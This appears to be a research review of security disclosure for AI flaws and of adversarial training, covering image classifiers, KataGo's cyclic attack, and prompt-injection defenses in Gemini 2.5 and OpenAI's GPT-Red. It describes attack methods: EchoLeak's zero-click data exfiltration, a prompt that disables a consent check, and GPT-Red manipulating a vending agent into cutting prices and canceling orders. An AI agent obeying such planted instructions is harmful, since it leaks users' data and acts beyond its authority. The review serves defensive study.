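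NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to models. NVIDIA proposes testing whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It says adversarial inputs and jailbreaks meet neither test, because the model is applying its parameters as trained and every other model has the same weakness. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for backdoors planted by deliberately poisoning the training data, because the compromised weights are a specific file that users can identify and replace.

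NVIDIA compares these attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that a database then runs as a command. The fault there lies with the application that passed the text on, not with the database. The comparison is imperfect because application programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, and nobody has found an equally reliable way to keep them apart. An application can limit what the model can read or do, but it can't make the model immune to these attacks.

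Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favors using existing systems for AI threats where possible. It cites the US government's AI Action Plan, which recommends that federal agencies use existing channels to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies. Without shared identifiers, two researchers can't easily tell whether they have reported the same flaw, and a customer can't ask a vendor whether it has fixed a particular one.

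For now, companies set their own rules. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other unwanted model behavior from its CVE policy and directs reporters to separate channels. It also generally assigns no CVE to problems on its own servers. Most people use its models through those servers, so the second rule would exclude many model flaws even without the first.

### Where the reports go

A finder's first difficulty is often that nobody has asked for the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws. Policies that did mention them varied widely in what they accepted:

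| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Google's policy excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That test is sensible for protecting other customers, but it doesn't account for people outside the product whom the user might harm with the answer. Google also said that complete mitigation might be infeasible. OpenAI argued that model safety problems are a poor fit for bounty programs because nobody can fix them directly, and Meta excluded problems that can't be reproduced consistently. Anthropic instead expanded its bounty program to include its models' safeguards.

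Companies that pay for AI flaws mostly pay the same rates as for other flaws. Of the 33 programs for which Piao and colleagues found public reward information, 20 used the same price structure for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. A company may also fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. The policy of Cursor, an AI code editor, did not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code.

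Attacks that transfer between models are more work to report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about each company's own systems, and there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Someone whose jailbreak works on three companies' models therefore has to file three reports. The forms require different information and have from 7 to 53 fields. Most identify the model only by name, although developers also need to know its version and whether the finder reached it through a website, an API or another company's product.

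Reporting a flaw, even to several vendors, may achieve little. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues reported that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt commercial language models, but they received little response, and most of the vendors did not fix the problem at that time.

Generative models also create a legal problem for people who find flaws in them. If a model produces sexual images of children, possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime, and few reporting systems give guidance on this. More generally, Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws promised legal protection for good-faith researchers, compared with 18% of the others.

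Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields that can send one report to many developers, flaw databases and coordinators, so that people don't have to file the same report separately with each. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, but nobody has yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

### Legal duties

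Laws on AI reporting mostly concern incidents, which Longpre and colleagues define as real events that have caused harm, loss or a policy violation, whereas a flaw may not have harmed anyone yet. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, sets out a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but a new jailbreak that a researcher reports privately would not normally count as one. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The US AI Action Plan's provisions on sharing vulnerabilities are recommendations.

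### EchoLeak, from report to fix

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. According to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, it was an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The attacker puts instructions in text that the assistant reads, in this case an email. The assistant follows them, looks up private data and puts it in the address of a link to the attacker's server. The user usually has to click the link for the data to leave, but EchoLeak worked without a click.

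Microsoft fixed the zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz, and the attack was public by June 11. The fix took between about 90 and 150 days, similar to the time for ordinary software. Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711, though OpenAI's policy is generally not to assign identifiers to server-side flaws. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

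The case went well by the standards of coordinated disclosure, but little about the fix is public. Microsoft described the problem as "AI command injection" and said that it had fully mitigated it, apparently without saying whether it had changed the model, a filter or the software around them. The CVE record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, has only a dash in the field for the affected version. Customers had nothing to install, and outsiders could not compare the product before and after the fix.

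The fix closed only one route in one product. Willison attributes this kind of theft to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Any assistant with all three is at risk. This class of flaw was still unfixed in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues got injected instructions past every defense they tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In August 2026, GCVE listed a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a software package for AI agents. The package asks a person for consent before an agent runs Python code on the user's machine, but a crafted prompt could make the agent pass along a setting that turned this check off. The fault was in the software surrounding the model, where programmers could find it, and Amazon corrected it in version 0.8.5. The fix removed that way around the consent check, though an attacker may still be able to get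 the agent to request harmful code.

### Whether to publish attacks

OpenAI asks people who find a vulnerability to keep it private until the company has "a solution or sufficient mitigation" in place. This delays publication by a few months for ordinary software, but if no one knows how to remove a weakness, a finder who waited for a full solution might never publish. When they can publish then depends on what OpenAI considers sufficient mitigation.

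The case for publishing attacks is that defenders need them for testing. In its note, CERT/CC recommends testing models on known attacks and points to three software libraries that contain them. Developers also tend to overestimate their defenses until outsiders attack them, as the many failed defenses in the previous section show. Since vendors rarely share reports with each other, publication may be the only way for the makers of other vulnerable models to learn about an attack.

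A working jailbreak is unusually easy to reuse. Anyone can paste it into a chat window, it may work on several companies' models, and users can't install an update to block it. Longpre and colleagues complain that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. They also acknowledge that attackers would target a central collection of unfixed flaws.

Publishing an attack method is easier to justify than publishing a prompt that works on a live product. Developers can build the method into their tests, while the finished prompt mainly helps people who couldn't have written it themselves. But this distinction is becoming less useful as AI agents get better at turning published methods into working attacks.

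### Time to fix and recurrence

There appear to be no public statistics on how long developers take to fix flaws in models, or on how often the flaws return. The CVE catalog can't be used to calculate these figures, because most model flaws never enter it. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorted entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI, but such a count misses every jailbreak that a company handles through a private channel.

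It would also be hard to decide what to count. In ordinary software, the time to fix a flaw is measured until the vendor releases corrected code. A developer who retrains a model on reported attacks, as the developer of the Go program KataGo did, may stop those exact attacks but leave close variants working. If someone finds such a variant a month later, it could count as a new flaw, the return of the old one, or evidence that the first fix never worked. Developers would have to agree on which before anyone could compare their records, and retest old attacks and their variants after each update.

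## What does retraining on attacks fix, and does repeating it converge?

Adversarial training patches a model while it is still learning. The developer generates attacks and trains the model to answer them correctly, rather than waiting for someone to report an attack. For image classifiers, this has held up better than any other defense without a proof, though it leaves many images vulnerable. For Go programs, where attacks are far harder to find, new attackers could still beat a network after nine rounds of attack and retraining.

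### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss J small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average of the worst losses small, where the worst loss for each input x is taken over its perturbation set B(x):

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of J(θ, x′, y) ].

The attacker's problem is the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer's is the minimum outside them. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for most networks, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step then goes as follows:

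1. Draw a batch of labeled images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current parameters. A common setting for small color images is ten steps of size 2/255 inside a budget of ε = 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, keeping their original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss.

Each update changes the parameters, so the next batch needs new attacks. With batches of 2,048, one training pass through 300 million images therefore takes about 146,000 rounds of attack and patching.

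*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. The multiple is nine rather than eleven because each attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the network's parameters.

Developers can also keep the unaltered images in the loss. The TRADES loss, a common choice, adds the ordinary loss on an unaltered image x to β times a measure of how much the network's output differs between x and its attacked version x′. A larger β favors robustness over ordinary accuracy.

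### Results on CIFAR-10

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank defended image classifiers by robust accuracy. They test each one with AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks, and replace the classifier's score if anyone finds a more effective attack. They generally exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization for each answer, because these features often just obfuscate the gradient.

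The table shows selected entries for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018, original training images | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019, with added unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021, with 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023, with 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
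| 2024, with 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 network is by Madry and colleagues, and the 2024 network is by Bartoldson and colleagues. Much of the progress between them came from extra training images, as one would expect if robust classifiers need far more data than ordinary ones. Image quality also matters, since the 2023 network did better than the 2021 network with the same architecture and half as many generated images.

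Of every 100 test images, the 2024 network gets about 6 wrong without an attack and another 20 wrong under attack. It was still first on RobustBench in April 2026.

*MeanSparse* (2024) added a processing step that removes small variations inside a trained network, and reported that this raised the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that approximated the gradient through the new step lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without the step.

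### How much further scale could go

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated what larger networks and more data would achieve. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, leaving only the loss E. B and E depend on image quality. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images.

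In a small study, people also scored around 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer fit their labels. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, had changed enough that people disagreed with the label "horse". A network that scored 100% would have to give answers that people consider wrong. The perturbation set at ε = 8/255 is evidently too large for some images, so part of the gap between 74% and 100% comes from a flaw in the test.

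Closing the rest of the gap by scale alone looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, roughly a billion times fewer. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. The group had already improved those methods, matching the previous leader with 20% less computation by balancing network size and data better.

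Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation for the slow progress. For each category, they sample from the set of all images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence, starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reaches that confidence. They then measure how many independent directions the samples spread over. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one category spread over only 10 to 20.

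If the set of images that a network calls "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any photograph is likely to lie close to it. Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of such sets in 18 networks and found that networks with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy. Even in the most robust networks, the dimension was still far from that of real photographs. The relationship is a correlation, and the sampled images may keep much of the noise they started from, which would affect the measured dimension. But like the scaling estimates, the result suggests that adversarial training moves networks toward human perception without bringing them close to it.

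### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy because it makes a network stop using patterns that are useful but easy to disturb. Suppose 3,072 inputs each average +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.3. Any single input is almost useless for predicting the class. But the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.3/√3072 ≈ 0.005, so its sign gives the correct class more than 99.9% of the time.

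An attacker with a budget of 0.031 (8/255) can shift each weak input by more than 0.02, its average distance from zero. The average of the shifted inputs usually points to the wrong class, and accuracy falls to about 2%. For each unit of weight on a weak input, the network gains 0.02 on average but loses 0.031 to the attacker, so adversarial training pushes these weights toward zero. If another input gives the correct class 90% of the time and the attacker can't reverse it, the network will rely on that input alone and be 90% accurate with or without an attack.

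On CIFAR-10, the measured loss of accuracy on ordinary images has shrunk. The 2018 network was 7.6 percentage points less accurate than the undefended one in the table, and the 2024 network was only 1.1 points less accurate. But the 2024 network is larger and had far more training data, so this comparison understates the loss. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the best undefended classifiers score close to 100%, so the loss is probably nearer six points.

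Developers can recover some accuracy by combining networks. One such ensemble on RobustBench has 95.19% ordinary accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. It makes fewer mistakes than the 2024 leader on ordinary images but more under attack.

### New attacks and other kinds of change

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes defenses in general as responses to specific attacks, rarely effective against others. In one of its examples, multi-step attacks later overcame adversarial training on single-step attacks. A network can bend the loss surface near each training image so that one large gradient step fails, but the shorter steps of PGD, a multi-step attack, can follow the bend.

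Training on PGD avoids most of this problem, as long as the attacker stays inside the same perturbation set. Bartoldson and colleagues note that robust accuracy is usually only about one percentage point higher under a 40-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack, which includes a random search that uses no gradient. So these networks also resist attacks they were not trained on.

Adversarially trained networks can still do badly on changes outside the set they were trained against. Croce and colleagues tested several networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against small pixel changes scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog alters brightness and contrast over large areas, often by far more than 8/255. Adversarial training does help on average across the benchmark's corruptions, such as noise and blur,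 but a developer can't assume it will help with any particular one.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Image attacks take so little compute that developers can generate new ones for every training batch. Researchers have used the board game Go to study the case where each new attack takes hundreds or thousands of processor-days to find, which limits a developer to a few rounds of retraining.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when these studies began, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits,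 roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. The attacking program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

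Wang and colleagues' first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that prevented such passes, and the attack lost all 1,000 games they tested. When they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a much more serious weakness.

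This second attack became known as the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily escape by capturing the small group, but it doesn't do this in time. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

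The attack won 97% of games against the 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 search visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo can need more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacking program loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from exploiting one weakness in KataGo rather than from general skill.

People can use the attack too. A co-author of the study, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others repeated it against several other leading programs. The attacking program also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either.

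### Why Go should have been easier to defend

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether KataGo and similar programs could learn to resist such attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They had several reasons for optimism. Go programs are far better than people at ordinary play, whereas image classifiers and language models were not far better than people at their own tasks at the time. An attacker can make only legal moves, so it has far fewer options than someone who can alter every pixel of an image. Go players already try to exploit each other's mistakes, and a perfect player would be both strong and robust, so the two goals don't inherently conflict.

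The developers also knew what they needed to fix. People can recognize the cyclic attack, and even an amateur can learn to stop it almost every time. Since the program plays far better than any person, it seems it should be able to learn the same thing from examples.

### Three defenses

Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a different kind of network. The table gives their main results and earlier ones from Wang and colleagues. Each attacker used 600 visits per move. An attacker's share of compute is all the compute used to train it and any earlier attacker it started from, divided by all the compute used to train the network it attacked.

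| Network attacked | Visits | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| 2022, undefended | 10,000,000 | Original cyclic | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Continuous cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Continuous cyclic | 27% | 13% |
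| May 2024 | 4,096 | Big cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Big cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| Ninth round | 4,096 | Ninth-round attacker | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth round | 65,536 | Ninth-round attacker | 42% | 26% |
| Ninth round | 512 | Atari | 81% | under 5% |
| Ninth round | 4,096 | Atari | 4% | under 5% |
| Ninth round | 512 | Stall | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | 512 | Original cyclic | 2.5% | 393% |
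| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues first put the original attacker's share at 14%. The 10% is a later estimate by Tseng and colleagues.)

**Hand-made positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its official self-play training games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games, even when KataGo's search was limited to 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against defended versions, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000, using a slightly different form of the cyclic attack.

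The December 2023 version had trained this way for a full year. Tseng and colleagues beat it with another variation of the cyclic attack and with a new "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions makes that recapture illegal, so a group of the attacker's stones that was effectively lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for moves that the rule forbids.

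In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the continuous cyclic attack's win rate from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which used a larger, more elongated ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

**Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues also ran a cycle of attack and defense, starting from the undefended 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. Of KataGo's training games, 18% were against the attacker and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general strength.

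After nine rounds, KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds in most games, but the attacker from the final round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers outside the cycle, without access to KataGo's intermediate versions. Both found new forms of the cyclic attack. One, the "atari" attacker, leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, although its training used less than 5% as much compute as KataGo's.

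Training the program to resist attacks also made it weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against the defended one, with both at 4,096 visits. Robustness may not inherently require this loss of strength.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds its representation of the board from small neighborhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that the network might have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method failed on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

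The transformer was vulnerable too. The original attack won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without retraining, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained attacker's total compute was several times the transformer's, mostly because it started from the original attacker, which had taken a lot of compute to train. The retraining alone took about 410 processor-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

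### What the defenses gained

Training on an attack reliably stopped that attack or made it rare, and took little compute. In the repeated rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

The defenses also made some new attacks less effective when KataGo searched more. The atari attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training no longer helped, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at high search. The ninth-round version at high search would therefore be safe from the attack that took the least compute in the study, but not from the ninth-round attacker.

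It is less clear that each patch made the next attack require more compute. Tseng and colleagues trained attackers against the December 2023 version and the May 2024 version, which had an additional patch. Both attackers started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version. The first took a further 1,098 processor-days of training. The second took only 293, about a quarter as many, yet won more often against its target. The researchers suspect that the first attacker was slow because of its long training schedule and because it happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack.

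### Why repeating the process did not settle it

Repeated attack and defense can converge in theory. If two rock-paper-scissors players each choose the move that beats the other's last one, they will cycle through the three moves forever. If each instead plays the best reply to the other's whole history, the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues point out that idealized forms of self-play have similar guarantees.

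KataGo's ninth-round training did keep games from all earlier rounds, which probably explains why old attacks did not return. But the guarantees assume that each player finds a best reply in every round, and they don't ensure convergence within a practical number of rounds. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and Tseng and colleagues ran only nine rounds with imperfect attackers. Nine rounds were not enough, but their result leaves open whether thousands would be.

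More troublingly, KataGo learned in each round to handle the versions of the attack it had trained on, but not the general idea that a ring can be captured. All the attackers in the cycle used a ring, varying its size, its position or the stones inside it. A person would recognize these as the same trick and could defend against each one just as easily. If a network has to train on nearly every version of an attack, the number of rounds it needs depends on how many versions exist, which nobody knows for Go.

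With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same weaknesses, so its training may never include a position in which its way of judging groups fails. They suggest training against more varied opponents and finding more efficient ways to generate attacks, and they think a large enough collection of attacks may make it possible to secure a Go program fully. Another option is to keep updating the program while attackers train against it, since all these attackers trained against fixed versions.

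Nobody appears to have published a new attack on KataGo, or a defense that withstands newly trained attackers, in 2025 or 2026. KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them.

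## How well does the cycle work for language models?

Developers of language models run the same loop of attack and retraining that researchers tried on Go programs, but with far more computing power. The loop has made prompt injection much harder for the attackers that developers test with. It is less clear how much harder prompt injection has become for an attacker who starts from scratch against the finished model.

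### How developers run the loop

Developers collect attacks from people paid to break the model, from real attackers who target the product, and increasingly from other language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that collections from the usual sources are too small, so a model soon learns their particular patterns and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

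Developers retrain the model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply a good answer to each attack and train the model to imitate it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another language model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method requires a reliable way to score answers but no example answers. With either method, developers then test the new version with attacks that were not used in training.

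A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing to answer, but refusal is a poor response to prompt injection because the user has asked for something legitimate. An agent that stopped work whenever an email looked suspicious would be secure but not very useful, so it has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email. Researchers therefore usually report both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks the model completes.

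### Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ran the cycle on its Gemini models. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation that an attacker wrote. The conversation also contains a private fact, such as a passport number, and the attack succeeds if Gemini uses a tool to send that fact to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the private fact in advance, so the planted text has to work across many conversations.

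Gemini 2.0 was easy to attack without added defenses. In every setting, at least one of three automated attacks found a text that worked in more than 70% of 500 test conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

Shi and colleagues then built training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. They generated realistic conversations with many different tools, histories and private facts.
2. They ran their automated attacks on these conversations and kept thousands of planted texts that succeeded.
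3. They produced a safe answer to each attack by adding a warning at the end of the prompt that told the model not to reveal private information. A second model helped them discard any answers that still followed the attacker.

They fine-tuned Gemini on the attacked conversations and the safe answers, so it in effect learned to respond as though it had seen the warning. They also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need step 3. The training data included the email tool, but they held out the calendar tool for testing.

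Old attacks made the result look very good. On 1,799 prompts with attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then ran their attacks afresh against the new model, with a passport number as the private fact:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
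| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average, but the drop varied widely between attacks. Beam Search, which adds a string of random-looking tokens, almost stopped working. In TAP, a language model writes attacks in ordinary sentences, tries several variations of the best ones and drops the weak ones. TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool.

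Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset some of the training's effect. A model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better, and the researchers had seen earlier versions of Gemini become easier to attack as the models improved. The training did not noticeably reduce the model's general usefulness. At its launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare answers.

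Putting the warning in the finished model's prompt helped far more than the retraining. The warning alone cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 100% to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. With both the warning and the retraining, the rate was 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But a blanket warning can also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues also think the warning probably suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and may do worse against longer attacks.

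They call adversarial training "necessary but not sufficient". They used the same attack methods to generate the training data and to test the trained model, so their figures don't show how well Gemini 2.5 resists other methods.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI replaced fixed attack methods with GPT-Red, a language model that Wallace and colleagues trained to attack other models while those models trained to resist it. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of an OpenAI production model. They describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

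One round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task for the defending model, such as searching the web or fixing code. It also picks one place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as a search result or the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as extracting private data, and usually sees the user's latest message and the original content.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts. It sends each one to the defender, sees what happens, and revises it.
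4. GPT-Red submits a final attack. If the attack passes a set of validity checks, the defender carries on with its task with the attack in place.
5. The program scores both models and updates them.

GPT-Red receives a reward if its final attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender receives one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise that score and the defender to lower it.

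The validity checks stop GPT-Red from winning in ways that no real attacker could. Someone who controls part of a web page, for example, can't change how the defender's search tool works. Programs and language models check that each attack stays within its limits, such as a maximum length or a required format, and an invalid attack earns nothing. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject any attack that already contains the harmful material and only asks the defender to translate it, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer.

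In early runs against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. In an experiment with nine of them, attacks that beat one defender often failed on another, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

A smaller experiment tested whether the attacker needs to learn. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed language model that could try out drafts, and one that learned alongside the defender. The learning attacker produced the most robust defender. Its later versions were also better than its earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, which is evidence against a rock-paper-scissors cycle. An attacker that trained alone against one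 defender did worse on models it had not trained against.

### GPT-Red compared with people

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. They replaced the human-written attacks with ones written by models and tested these on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to submit a single attack without testing it, and better when it could try out drafts. GPT-Red succeeded in the most scenarios.

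Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Their comparison couldn't fully test this because the competition had already fixed the scenarios and goals.

They also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and canceling another customer's order.

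### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors to train each production model since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out for testing one dataset from each kind of task and all agentic coding tasks, in which the model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in its best result. Some of the failures were due to grading errors.

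GPT-5.6 did better in the competition scenarios. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red attack each model from GPT-5.3 onward, and GPT-Red's average success rate fell with every release, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people wrote for the competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. The gain was largest on a family of attacks that an earlier trained attacker had specialized in. GPT-5.1, which had no training on attacks of this strength, resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

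OpenAI made these measurements on its own models. GPT-Red supplied most of the test attacks as well as the training attacks, so GPT-5.6 had already trained on many attacks from GPT-Red. The human-written attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but people wrote them for earlier models. They are a fixed test, like the old attacks that made Gemini 2.5 look much safer than it was.

Other features of the tests make GPT-5.6 look weaker than it would be in use. Wallace and colleagues tested the model without the filters and other defenses that surround it in a product, and they gave GPT-Red repeated access to the model, which many real attackers would lack. GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations of several turns and jailbreaks, so the results are weaker evidence about robustness in those areas. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness is still "far from solved".

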